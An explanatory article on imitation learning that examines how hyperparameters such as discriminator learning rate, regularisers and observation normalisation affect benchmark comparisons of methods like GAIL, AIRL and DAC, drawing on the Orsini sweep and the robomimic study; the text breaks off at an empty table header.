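# When hyperparameters matter more than the algorithm in imitation learning, and how to compare methods fairly

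## Imitation learning and the settings it depends on

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a skill from recorded examples of an expert performing it. In reinforcement learning, a designer instead writes a reward function that defines success at each step, and the agent finds by trial and error which actions collect the most reward. Many tasks are easy to demonstrate but hard to write a good reward function for. For example, a person can guide a robot gripper to a block without being able to write a formula for what made the movement good. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traces imitation learning from autonomous driving in 1988 and helicopter flight in 2004 to present-day robot control, navigation and game-playing.

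Researchers have published many imitation learning algorithms, usually with a benchmark table in which the new algorithm outperforms the others. Each algorithm also depends on hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers fix before training starts, such as the learning rate or the scaling of the inputs. Papers mostly report these settings in an appendix, but they can affect results a great deal. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), a study of more than 500,000 trained agents, found that input scaling often changed scores much more than the choice of reward function or reinforcement learning algorithm did.

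### Demonstrations and behavioural cloning

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of an expert's observations and actions. The expert may be a person, but in most benchmark work it is an agent trained with reinforcement learning on the true reward. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot used in many of these benchmarks, each observation is a list of 11 numbers describing the body's position and motion, and each action is a list of 3 numbers that drive the joints. For the simulated Humanoid, the lists have 376 and 17 numbers. The policy is the function that maps observations to actions, here a neural network.

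The simplest way to obtain a policy is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a after observation s. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise

loss = average of −log π(a | s) over all pairs (s, a) in the demonstrations.

The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to what the expert did. Other measures of error, such as the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's, can replace the logarithm. Even this simple method requires choosing several settings. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) used cloning as a baseline, training a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on batches of 128 examples. They held back 30% of the data and stopped training when the error on that part no longer fell. Another researcher could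 reasonably have chosen differently for each of these settings.

A well-known weakness of cloning is that the network is trained only on situations the expert reached, but its own mistakes lead it to other situations when it acts. Suppose it errs with probability ε per step in familiar situations, an episode lasts H steps, and each step is worth at most one point. The chance of an error during the episode is at most εH. After an error, the agent may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, and it can lose all the remaining points, at most H. The expected loss is therefore at most εH². With one error per thousand steps, this bound is 10 points out of 100 for a 100-step episode, and all 1,000 points for a 1,000-step episode.

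How bad this is in practice depends on assumptions. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the H² to the learner's inability to recover from mistakes, and proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid it, even one that can query the expert during training. Foster and colleagues add assumptions that often fit neural networks better: the policy uses the same weights at every time step, and the policy class contains the expert. If the expert is also deterministic, cloning with the logarithmic loss has an error bound that grows only linearly with H. In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with total reward held to a fixed scale, the gap to the expert did not widen as episodes got longer. The standard analysis with a squared or hinge loss gives no such guarantee, so the choice of loss affects which theoretical guarantees are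 available.

### One turn of the adversarial loop

Unlike behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation learning has the policy act in the environment during training, so the policy gets practice in the situations that its own mistakes produce. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and reinforcement learning trains the policy, with rewards for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as expert. Modern versions repeat this process many thousands of times.

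The policy first acts in the environment. Each transition (an observation, the action taken and the next observation) goes into a replay buffer, from which later steps draw their training batches. The settings at this stage include the size of the buffer, the scaling of observations, the amount of random noise added to actions for exploration, and how the program records the end of an episode. Some implementations start from a cloned policy and others from a random one.

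Next, the discriminator receives a batch of transitions, half from the demonstrations and half from the policy, and outputs the probability D that each came from the expert. Its loss is the average of −log D over the expert's half plus the average of −log(1 − D) over the policy's half. (Ho and Ermon define D as the probability of *not* being expert, so formulas copied between papers may need D and 1 − D swapped.) The designer chooses the network's size, its learning rate and whether its input includes actions or only observations. The designer usually also adds a regulariser, a penalty or constraint that keeps the discriminator from fitting the few available demonstrations too closely. A discriminator that is too accurate makes training harder, since it can rate nearly everything the policy does as equally unlike the expert.

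A formula then converts D into the learned reward, which is higher the more expert-like the transition looks. The formulas in use differ in whether the reward can be negative, which matters when episodes can end early. The designer may also cap very large rewards. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) recomputes the reward with the latest discriminator each time it draws a transition from the buffer, so the same stored transition can earn different rewards at different points in training.

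The last step updates the critic and the policy. The critic is a network that estimates future reward. In the common off-policy methods, which reuse experience gathered by earlier versions of the policy, training pulls its estimate for an action towards

r + γ × (the critic's estimate for the next observation and action),

where r is the learned reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. This step brings in the most familiar settings: the base reinforcement learning algorithm, γ, the sizes and learning rates of both networks, and the number of updates per step of experience. The changed policy goes back to collecting experience, so a setting that enters at one step alters the data that all the others receive. Orsini and colleagues varied 57 settings in their first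 sweep of this loop.

### How a trained policy gets its score

The learned reward can't reliably measure success because it changes as the discriminator changes. If imitation were perfect, the discriminator's output D would be 0.5 everywhere, so the reward would be the same everywhere and wouldn't measure task performance. Benchmark studies therefore use the environment's own reward, which they hid from the learner. The return is the sum of that reward over an episode, and a rollout is one evaluation episode of a trained policy.

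Returns on different tasks have different scales, so papers often convert them:

normalised score = (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return).

Normalised scores put a random policy at 0 and the expert at 1. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Ho and Ermon report a return of −282 for a random policy and 4,463 for the expert. Behavioural cloning from 4 demonstrations, each thinned to about 50 observation–action pairs, had a return of −494, which is a normalised score of −0.04 and slightly worse than the random policy. With 25 demonstrations, its normalised score rose to 0.84. Their adversarial method scored 1.01 with only 4 demonstrations.

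Normalised scores depend on the reference values used to calculate them, so scores from different papers are comparable only if those values agree. A Hopper return of 2,798 is 1.0 by the reference scores of Orsini and colleagues but about 0.78 by those of Ho and Ermon, who had a stronger expert and an earlier version of the task.

Training is also partly random because the initial weights, exploration noise and batch order vary. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices in one training run, so running the same configuration with several seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. Running more rollouts of a single trained policy doesn't show this, because it measures only how much that policy's episodes vary. Kostrikov and colleagues used 10 seeds with 10 rollouts each. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2023), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, used 10 seeds and ran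 30 rollouts for each after every 10,000 steps of training.

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training. Performance can fall as well as rise during training, so the choice of checkpoint affects the reported result. Arulkumaran and Lillrank report returns at the end of training. Orsini and colleagues average ten evaluations spread across the run, which favours a configuration that learns quickly over one that reaches the same performance later.

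### What a name covers

The best-known adversarial methods are GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning, from Ho and Ermon), AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) and DAC (discriminator-actor-critic, from Kostrikov and colleagues). AIRL comes from Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. All three run a version of the loop above. They differ in how they fill its slots, and the original papers filled them like this:

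| | GAIL | AIRL | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of learned reward | always positive | either | either |
| Base learner | TRPO | any; TRPO in the robot experiments | TD3 |
| Policy data for the discriminator | current policy | includes the previous 20 iterations | whole replay buffer |
| Discriminator regulariser | none in the algorithm | none in the algorithm | gradient penalty |
| After an episode ends | zero reward, implicitly | zero reward, implicitly | learned reward |

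TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) limits how far each update can move the policy and needs fresh experience for each update. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) is off-policy and learns from the buffer. The gradient penalty discourages the discriminator's output from changing too sharply between similar inputs.

DAC differs from GAIL in every row, so its advantage could come from any of these differences or from several together. Kostrikov and colleagues report that DAC needs about a tenth as much environment interaction as GAIL on average. In their own baselines, changing only the base learner also reduced the interaction needed on one task, though both versions were called GAIL. GAIL with TRPO took up to 25 million steps, and replacing TRPO with a related method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), cut this to about 10 million on that task.

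The reward formula alone can also produce behaviour that looks like imitation. In another test on Hopper, the same team froze an untrained discriminator so that it output 0.5 for every input. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet it reached roughly a third of the expert's return and beat behavioural cloning. GAIL's formula gives a positive reward at every step, and a fall ends the episode in Hopper, so the agent is rewarded for staying upright, which is a large part of the task.

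Fu and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by using TRPO for every method in their robot experiments. They found a negligible difference between AIRL and GAIL on standard benchmarks. AIRL scored higher on HalfCheetah (1,840 against 1,643) and lower on the four-legged Ant (1,239 against 1,359). But the two discriminators had different network structures, and the paper describes reusing older policy data only for AIRL. These differences make it hard to attribute a small gap in either direction to the methods' central ideas.

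That idea does have a use that these benchmarks do not test. AIRL was designed to recover a reward that still works after the environment changes. With two of the Ant's legs disabled, a new policy trained on the reward AIRL had learned from the intact robot scored 130, while GAIL's policy for the intact robot, reused unchanged, scored −59.

The line between algorithm and hyperparameters is a convention that varies from paper to paper. DAC presents the discriminator's replay buffer as part of its contribution, whereas Orsini and colleagues treat it as another setting, with a size between 300,000 and 3 million transitions. The original AIRL pseudocode allows "any policy optimization method", and *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) still describes AIRL that way. Arulkumaran and Lillrank go furthest. Their GAIL runs on a common off-policy learner, and an automatic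 search chooses among options that include AIRL's reward formula, several regularisers and three discriminator losses. This is a sensible way to get a strong GAIL, but the result is quite a different program from the GAIL in a 2016 paper, so "GAIL beat method X" means something different in each.

A small example shows what is at stake. The normalised scores below are invented.

| | Raw inputs | Rescaled inputs |
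|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Method B | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Rescaling the inputs raises method A's score by 0.33 and method B's by 0.27, while switching methods never changes the score by more than 0.04. Suppose a paper introducing B compares B on rescaled inputs with an older score for A on raw inputs. It would report 0.79 against 0.48, a gain of 0.31, and readers would conclude that B is much better, even though A scores slightly higher when both use rescaled inputs.

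## A study of 500,000 agents, and why settings cannot be tested one at a time

The invented table above has one setting with two values, so four training runs would fill it. A real adversarial imitation program has dozens of settings. With only two values each, 43 settings would give almost nine trillion combinations. Nobody can train that many agents, so Orsini and colleagues sampled the combinations at random.

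### One program, sampled at random

The researchers wrote a single program whose options cover most of AIRL and DAC, along with ideas from other papers and a few that they had not seen in print. They ran it on ten tasks, each a simulated environment paired with a source of demonstrations. Five tasks involve walking or running robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid). The other five, from a suite called Adroit, involve a five-fingered robot hand that has to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and the hammer each appear twice, once with demonstrations from a trained agent and once with a person's. Each task had 11 demonstrations, from which the researchers kept every 20th observation–action pair.

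For each agent, the program chose the value of every setting independently from a short list, with each value equally likely. The discriminator's learning rate, for instance, could take six values between 10⁻⁶ and 3×10⁻⁴, and its regulariser could be any of seven methods or none. The first sweep, called "wide", covered 57 settings with 12,083 configurations per task, or about 120,000 agents. The researchers then removed options that clearly did badly, including PPO, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.997, the smallest critics and a reward formula called FAIRL. The next sweep, called "main", covered 43 settings with 25,334 configurations per task, or about 250,000 agents, and most of the study's conclusions come from it. A third sweep and some smaller experiments make up the rest of the half million.

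Because the draws are independent, every agent can be used in the comparison for every setting. In the main sweep, each of the eight regulariser options appears in roughly 3,200 agents per task, and each pairing of a regulariser with a learning rate appears in roughly 530. Those groups are large enough to examine pairs of settings, but they shrink quickly when three or four settings have to match. A one-at-a-time test, which starts from a default configuration and changes a single setting, needs far fewer runs but measures the effect of that setting only when the others are at their defaults.

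### Two ways to measure the effect of a choice

To compare regularisers on Ant, for example, Orsini and colleagues group the agents by regulariser and take the 95th percentile of the scores in each group. They call this the conditional 95th percentile, and it corresponds to a modest amount of tuning. A random configuration has a 0.95 chance of scoring below it, so 13 of them all score below it with probability 0.95¹³, or about 0.51. Someone who fixes the regulariser, tries 13 random configurations of the other settings and keeps the best therefore has about an even chance of beating that score.

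By the same reasoning, the 90th percentile corresponds to a budget of about 7 tries and the 99th to about 69. The table gives these percentiles for all agents on three of the tasks, using the normalised score averaged over training.

| Task and sweep | About 7 tries (90th) | About 13 tries (95th) | About 69 tries (99th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, wide | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Hopper, main | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
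| Ant, wide | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Ant, main | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Humanoid, wide | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Humanoid, main | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

Choosing a percentile thus amounts to choosing a tuning budget. Going from 13 tries to 69 raises the main-sweep score on Humanoid from 0.53 to 0.79, but adds only 0.08 on Hopper. An option that does very well only when carefully tuned could therefore rank below an alternative at 13 tries but above it at 69.

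The scores also depend heavily on which values the researchers sampled. Pruning the lists of values raised the 95th percentile score on Ant from 0.31 to 0.72. Reaching a main-sweep score also takes more work than its 13 tries suggest, because those tries sample from ranges that 120,000 earlier agents helped to narrow. A researcher who starts from the wide ranges should expect scores closer to those in the wide rows.

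Orsini and colleagues recompute each percentile 20 times, each time on a random half of the runs, and plot the spread as error bars. These show how much the estimate depends on which runs were sampled, but not how much it would change with different hyperparameter ranges.

Their other analysis compares how often a value occurs in the best 5% of configurations with how often it occurs overall. Each regulariser option appears in an eighth of all configurations. If one appeared in a quarter of the top group, the ratio between the two frequencies would be 2, and a configuration using that option would have a 10% chance of reaching the top group instead of 5%. A ratio above 1 suggests that the value helps, but doesn't measure how much. On Hopper, the scores at the 90th and 95th percentiles of the main sweep differ by only 0.05, so a value could be much more common in the top group than overall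 and still improve the score very little.

Both analyses use only the highest-scoring configurations. An option that fails completely in half of all configurations can still rank well if its best tenth perform well, which is fine for someone who can tune but a problem for someone who gets only one attempt. Each configuration was also trained only once per task, so some of the top scores are partly due to lucky seeds.

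Pooling over all the other settings can also hide good combinations. A value that works very well with one setting and badly with five others gets a mediocre pooled result. FAIRL may be an example. This reward formula did much worse than the others in the wide sweep, mostly because of poor results with off-policy learners, and capping large rewards helped it considerably. The researchers dropped it before the main sweep, so they never retested it with the settings that suited it.

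### Regularisation and the discriminator's learning rate

The discriminator's regulariser and learning rate are the clearest case of two settings that depend on each other. The table describes the four best-known of the study's seven regularisers. The last column gives the strengths that worked best in the main sweep.

| Regulariser | What it does | Best strength |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Adds λ(slope − k)² to the loss, where the slope is how fast the output changes with the input, measured at random points between expert and policy transitions | λ = 1 |
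| Spectral normalisation | Divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value (the most it can stretch an input), which caps the slope of the whole network | fixed cap of 1 per matrix |
| Dropout | Sets a random share of inputs and hidden units to zero during training | 50% of inputs, 75% of hidden units |
| Weight decay | Shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each update | λ = 10, far above the usual values |

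In the pooled results, spectral normalisation did best. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay performed about equally well, only slightly behind it. This surprised Orsini and colleagues, who had never seen dropout or weight decay used in adversarial imitation, where the gradient penalty was common. Most regularisers have a strength to tune, and random sampling favours those that still work when the strength is poorly chosen. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using the best strength for each regulariser, and the ranking stayed the same.

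The researchers also split the same agents by the discriminator's learning rate. For three of the eight regulariser options, scores rose significantly as the rate fell. These were no regulariser, an entropy bonus (which rewards the discriminator for being less certain) and PUGAIL (a loss that assumes some of the policy's transitions are already as good as the expert's). All three did best at 10⁻⁶, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rates for the policy and critic, 10⁻⁴ to 3×10⁻⁴. The other regularisers were not very sensitive to the rate. Since 10⁻⁶ was the lowest value in the main sweep, the researchers ran an extra sweep with lower rates, which brought no improvement.

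Such a low rate might work because the discriminator then learns too slowly to overfit the 11 demonstrations before the policy has improved. The program used the Adam optimiser, which moves each weight by about the learning rate at most in one update. At 10⁻⁶, a weight needs around a million updates to move by 1, compared with about 3,300 at 3×10⁻⁴. Orsini and colleagues similarly suspect that a very low rate acts as a regulariser when nothing inside the network does, and they point out that PUGAIL and the entropy bonus change only the loss. This explanation is incomplete, because Mixup, which trains the discriminator on blends of expert and policy transitions, also leaves the inside of the network unchanged, yet it didn't need the low rate.

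This dependence distorts the pooled comparison. If an unregularised discriminator worked only at 10⁻⁶, one of the six rates in the list, five sixths of its configurations would fail, and the top 5% of all its runs would be the top 30% of its runs at the right rate. Its conditional 95th percentile would then be roughly the best result from 2 tries at the right rate, compared with 13 tries for a regulariser that tolerates any rate. The real effect was less extreme, but Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap between regularised and unregularised discriminators comes from this sensitivity. The gap would have looked larger with more high rates in the list and smaller with fewer.

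They then compared the regularisers directly, using 30 seeds. They chose the best learning rate and observation normalisation for each regulariser on each task, and set every other hyperparameter to its best value from the main sweep. On HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, agents did very well without a regulariser, and adding one gave little or no improvement. Regularisers still helped on Humanoid and the hand-manipulation tasks, where several usually did about equally well. Spectral normalisation was among the best there, except on the two tasks with human demonstrations, where PUGAIL did better.

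Other settings depend on each other too. On Ant, the effect of a regulariser varied a good deal with how the program normalised observations. AIRL's discriminator includes a term for the current policy's action probabilities, and this term lowered scores mainly because it worked badly with SAC (soft actor-critic, an off-policy learner). Smaller batches did better when the researchers held fixed the number of times the agent reuses each stored transition, but batch size made almost no difference when they trained on exactly one batch per environment step. Someone testing batch size alone could therefore reach either conclusion, depending on what else stayed fixed.

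### Is a gradient penalty necessary?

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) had earlier reached a much stronger conclusion about regularisation in *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*. They argued that off-policy adversarial imitation needs a learned reward that is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds some fixed number. In their experiments, only the gradient penalty limited the slope well enough for the agent to match the expert.

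In their explanation, a discriminator that overfits produces a learned reward with narrow peaks around the expert's transitions. The critic trains on its own estimates of future reward, so it reproduces these peaks and steers the policy toward them. Methods that add up rewards over a whole rollout are less affected because a single peak adds little to a long sum.

They support this with a bound, which in simplified form goes as follows. Suppose the slope of the learned reward is at most δ, and one step of the environment and the policy enlarges a small difference by at most a factor L. A small change now can alter the reward k steps later by at most δLᵏ times its size, and the critic discounts this by γᵏ. Adding up all future steps gives

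slope of the critic ≤ δ(1 + γL + (γL)² + …) = δ / (1 − γL), if γL is below 1.

A smooth reward therefore keeps the critic smooth, as long as the environment and policy don't enlarge differences too quickly.

The experiments used SAM, an off-policy method closely related to DAC, on simulated robots with 10 demonstrations. Without the gradient penalty, the agent collected almost no reward. Spectral normalisation alone helped slightly. Combining it with label smoothing, which replaces the expert's target label of 1 with random values between 0.7 and 1.2, helped considerably but still left the agent far below the expert. With the gradient penalty, the agent came close to expert performance, and the difference was large on every task except the easiest. In on-policy GAIL, agents reached top performance without the penalty, and on Ant and HalfCheetah they reached it sooner than with the penalty.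 This fits the explanation based on the critic. Blondé and colleagues concluded that the penalty was both necessary and sufficient off-policy, "in our computational setting".

That qualification turned out to matter. The table shows what they held fixed and what the main sweep varied.

| | Blondé and colleagues | Orsini and colleagues, main sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator learning rate | 5×10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ to 3×10⁻⁴ |
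| Policy and critic learning rate | 2.5×10⁻⁴ | 3×10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ |
| Discriminator network | 2 hidden layers of 100 units | 1 to 3 layers of 16 to 512 units |
| Replay buffer | 100,000 transitions | 300,000 to 3 million |
| Runs | 5 seeds, each with 16 parallel workers | 1 run per configuration and task |

Blondé and colleagues searched over the penalty's strength, its target slope and the discount factor, and tried different ways of exploring, but they report no search over the discriminator's learning rate. The rate they used is 500 times the best rate for an unregularised discriminator in the later sweep, and is above that sweep's range. They therefore compared an agent with a tuned penalty to an unregularised agent whose learning rate probably didn't suit it.

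The later results show that agents don't generally need the penalty on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, since unregularised agents did very well on all four. The learning rate probably explains some of the disagreement, but it can't easily explain all of it, because spectral normalisation was weak in one study and the best regulariser in the other, where it worked well at every learning rate in the range. The studies also used different replay buffers, discriminator networks and base learners. Neither group reran the other's agent with only the learning rate changed, which would take little compute and be informative.

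Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022) revised the journal version of their paper in January of that year, about seven months after the large sweep appeared, and they respond to the sweep directly in the current preprint. They describe the two sets of results as complementary. They note that gradient penalties and spectral normalisation, which limit the slope explicitly, were among the top performers in the sweep. They argue that dropout, weight decay and mixup could match those methods because they limit the slope indirectly. Dropout at rate r, for example, multiplies each layer's maximum slope by 1 − r. Blondé and colleagues still maintain that limiting the slope "seems essential".

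This is a reasonable account of why ordinary regularisers work, but the reply doesn't discuss the learning rate or the agents that did well with no regulariser. The claim that off-policy imitation needs an explicit gradient penalty is wrong for the four easier robots, but the broader claim that the learned reward must be smooth could still be right. A discriminator trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ may have gentle slopes because its weights have moved so little. The bound shows that a smooth reward is enough for a smooth critic, but it doesn't show that an unpenalised discriminator must produce a steep reward, so it doesn't settle the question. Measuring the slopes of the successful unregularised discriminators would test the broader claim, but Orsini and colleagues report no such measurements.

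### Regularisation in later studies

Newer work shows that the choice of regulariser can still decide which method wins. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) introduces DAIL, which uses a reward formula found by an automated evolutionary search. The paper compares DAIL with GAIL under several of the regularisers from the large sweep, and with no regulariser. DAIL won in three of the five cases, so a paper that tested only one case could have reported a win for either method.

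A regulariser can also help one method and harm another. *DecompGAIL* (2025), a study of simulated traffic, reports that gradient penalties modestly improved an older GAIL-based method but made the new method's driving less realistic overall. It suggests this is because collisions and leaving the road are abrupt events, so a discriminator that detects them needs a steep slope at the boundary, which the penalty discourages. The penalty's weight was fixed at 1 in these tests, so a weaker penalty might have done less harm, but applying the same penalty to both methods for fairness would have put the new method at a disadvantage.

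Theoretical work gives other reasons to regularise. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses an algorithm that penalises large learned rewards and keeps the policy close to a reference. It proves that, with K episodes of practice and N demonstrations, the gap to the expert shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N. The result holds for fixed regularisation strengths and measures the gap on an objective that includes the penalties. It supports regularisation as a way to learn from less data, but doesn't address whether a slow discriminator needs it.

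Practice has changed less than the sweep might suggest. A baseline in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses a gradient penalty of strength 10 and trains its reward network at a learning rate of 8×10⁻⁴, slightly higher than the policy's 7.3×10⁻⁴. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) also trains its discriminator at 8×10⁻⁴, and its agent at 3×10⁻⁴. These rates may well be fine with suitable regularisation, but removing the regulariser while keeping such a rate would be a poor test of whether the method needs one. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) cites the sweep in adopting spectral normalisation and reports that it seemed to help, but acknowledges that it did not run rigorous statistical tests on some of its implementation choices.

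Some researchers still tune settings one at a time. *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem* (2025), which trains agents to copy a player's strategy in a video game, adjusted five settings in turn, including GAIL's learning rate, and kept the others constant. This is understandable for a small project, but it finds the best learning rate only for the values that the other settings had at the time.

No later study appears to have repeated the full sweep, and recent comparisons are usually far smaller. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), for example, compares three policies on five simulated manipulation tasks with five seeds. Orsini and colleagues released their program, the raw results and an analysis notebook, so other researchers can recompute the percentiles for a different tuning budget, or split the scores by another pair of settings, without training new agents.

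## Preparing the inputs: normalisation and the choice of observations

Before training, a researcher chooses which measurements the networks receive and how to scale them. In adversarial imitation and robot manipulation, both choices can change results as much as switching algorithms.

### Rescaling the observations

The standard method treats each coordinate of the observation separately:

normalised value = (x − μ) / max(σ, 0.001),

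where μ is the coordinate's mean and σ its standard deviation. The results have a mean near 0 and usually a standard deviation near 1, so a joint angle of a few hundredths and a speed of several units reach the network at similar sizes. The floor of 0.001 prevents division by zero when a coordinate never changes. Orsini and colleagues applied this formula to the inputs of the policy, the critic and the discriminator.

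They compared two sources for μ and σ. Fixed normalisation computes them once from the demonstrations, while online normalisation keeps updating them from all the observations the agent has met so far. Fixed statistics keep the inputs stable, but they describe only situations the expert reached, so a robot lying on the floor may produce observations many standard deviations from the mean. Online statistics follow the agent's own experience, but as they change during training, the same stored observation becomes a different input.

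Fixed statistics could do harm. Suppose, for example, that an observation has two coordinates: the robot's forward speed, and a sensor reading that has nothing to do with walking and barely changes in the demonstrations.

| | Forward speed | Sensor reading |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's mean | 3.0 | 0.500 |
| Expert's standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.0002 |
| Agent's mean | 1.0 | 0.520 |
| Agent's standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.010 |
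| Gap between the means, raw inputs | 2.0 | 0.020 |
| Gap after fixed normalisation | 2.0 | 20 |
| Gap after online normalisation | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With raw inputs, the discriminator would need a very large weight on the sensor to use it, so it will probably learn about speed first. Fixed normalisation divides the sensor's gap by the floor of 0.001, which makes it ten times as large as the gap in speed. Without the floor, the sensor's gap would be 100. Even with the floor, the discriminator can separate agent from expert almost perfectly by the sensor alone, so its reward gives the policy little information about walking.

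Regularisation wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Spectral normalisation caps the slope of the discriminator's score (its output before conversion to a probability) at 1, but the cap applies to the inputs after scaling. With fixed normalisation, the sensor could shift the score by up to 20, while speed could shift it by only 2. With raw inputs, the limits would be 0.02 for the sensor and 2 for speed. This might be why the best regulariser on Ant depended on how the program normalised observations.

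That explanation is still a hypothesis, because the sweep doesn't test it. One easy test would be to raise the floor from 0.001 to 0.1, since this would shrink the sensor's gap to 0.2 and leave speed unchanged. Another would be to normalise the inputs of the policy and critic but not those of the discriminator.

The sweep shows that the choice of normalisation often matters more than the reward function or the reinforcement learning algorithm, and that no option is best in every environment. Normalising improved scores significantly in some environments and lowered them in others, and the better source of statistics for normalising also varied. Orsini and colleagues list a best value for every setting in their main sweep, and normalisation is the only one whose entry reads "depends on the environment". They plot the results for each task as bars without printed values, so the paper gives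 no exact figure for the effect on, say, Humanoid. Including actions in the discriminator's input mattered much less, since on most tasks a discriminator given only observations did almost as well.

Reinforcement learning on the true reward shows a similar pattern. *NASDAQ* (2026), which introduces a reinforcement learning method, reports returns averaged over five seeds on the same five walking and running robots, with and without simple observation normalisation. These runs leave out the method's auxiliary training task.

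| Robot | Raw observations | Normalised observations |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 4,977 | 9,658 |
| Ant | 6,716 | 7,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 16,233 | 16,374 |
| Walker2d | 5,460 | 5,515 |
| Hopper | 1,959 | 1,697 |

Humanoid is the only environment where the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, and normalisation nearly doubled the return there. Adding the auxiliary task afterwards raised the return by only about 600 points. No discriminator was involved, so a misled discriminator can't fully explain why normalisation matters. Some of the effect must come through the policy and the critic.

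### The robomimic study

The agents discussed so far practise in a simulator. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied robot arms that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. The study is usually called robomimic, after the code released with it.

It has five simulated tasks of increasing difficulty. In Lift, an arm picks up a cube, and in Can it moves a drinks can to another bin. In Square, it fits a square nut over a rod. In Transport, two arms clear a bin, take a hammer out of a closed container and hand it over. In Tool Hang, an arm assembles a small frame and hangs a wrench on it. Lift, Can and Tool Hang also have real-robot versions. Most simulated tasks come with 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, and all except Tool Hang have another 300 from six operators of mixed skill.

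The researchers compared six methods:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| BC | Behavioural cloning from the current observation |
| BC-RNN | Cloning with a recurrent network, which carries a memory of recent observations |
| HBC | Cloning in two levels: one network proposes a subgoal and another predicts actions to reach it |
| BCQ | Offline reinforcement learning that considers only actions resembling those in the data |
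| CQL | Offline reinforcement learning that deliberately keeps its value estimates low |
| IRIS | HBC with a learned value function that chooses among subgoals |

Each method was trained with three seeds, and each policy was evaluated regularly during training, with 50 rollouts per evaluation. The reported score is the success rate at each run's best evaluation, averaged over the seeds.

Each policy received one of two sets of observations. Both include the gripper's position and orientation and the positions of its fingers, nine numbers per arm in total. One set adds the exact poses of the objects, which only a simulator can supply. The other adds camera images instead, including a view from the robot's wrist.

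### More information, worse policies

Mandlekar and colleagues then changed the inputs of BC-RNN, their strongest method overall. One change added the velocities of the gripper and its fingers, eight more numbers per arm. Another added the positions and velocities of the arm's joints, 21 numbers in all. For policies that use images, they also tried removing the wrist camera and removing random image shifts. These shifts are a form of data augmentation that crops each training image at a slightly different place, so the policy learns not to depend on exact pixel positions. The table gives success rates in per cent for policies trained on demonstrations from experienced operators.

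| Inputs of BC-RNN | Square, object poses | Transport, object poses | Square, images | Transport, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 84.0 | 71.3 | 82.0 | 72.0 |
| Add gripper velocities | 42.7 | 8.7 | 64.7 | 64.7 |
| Add joint positions and velocities | 39.3 | 10.0 | 58.0 | 70.7 |
| Remove image shifts | – | – | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| Remove wrist camera | – | – | 74.7 | 41.3 |

The added velocities are accurate and describe the robot's own motion, yet they halved success on Square and nearly eliminated it on Transport. Success fell less for policies that used images, although their losses were larger when the demonstrations came from all six operators. With those demonstrations, adding gripper velocities cut the success of image policies from 76.7% to 46.7% on Square and from 42.0% to 10.0% on Transport, while policies that used object poses fell from 78.0% to 16.0% and from 65.3% to 2.0%.

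Mandlekar and colleagues suggest that the policies overfit to information they don't need. A more specific possibility is that the policies learn to continue their current motion. The actions in this study are small movements of the gripper, and people move smoothly, so the current velocity is a good guess at the next action in the recordings. A policy that learns this pattern will fit the demonstrations well, but it may fail when the arm has to stop, turn or grasp. This can't be the full explanation, because BC-RNN remembers recent positions and could already estimate velocity from them. The researchers had also tuned the network on Square and Transport and don't report retuning it for the longer inputs, so tuning might recover some of the loss.

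The image results carried over to a real robot. On the real version of Can, the default policy succeeded in 22 of 30 rollouts. It succeeded in 8 without image shifts and in 13 without the wrist camera. The team did no tuning on the real robot, so these results don't come from settings chosen to favour the default.

### Input effects beside algorithm gaps

The same study allows a direct comparison between changing the inputs and changing the method. This table shows how many percentage points BC-RNN loses with each input change, and how much lower three other methods score than BC-RNN with the default inputs.

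| | Square, object poses | Transport, object poses | Square, images | Transport, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
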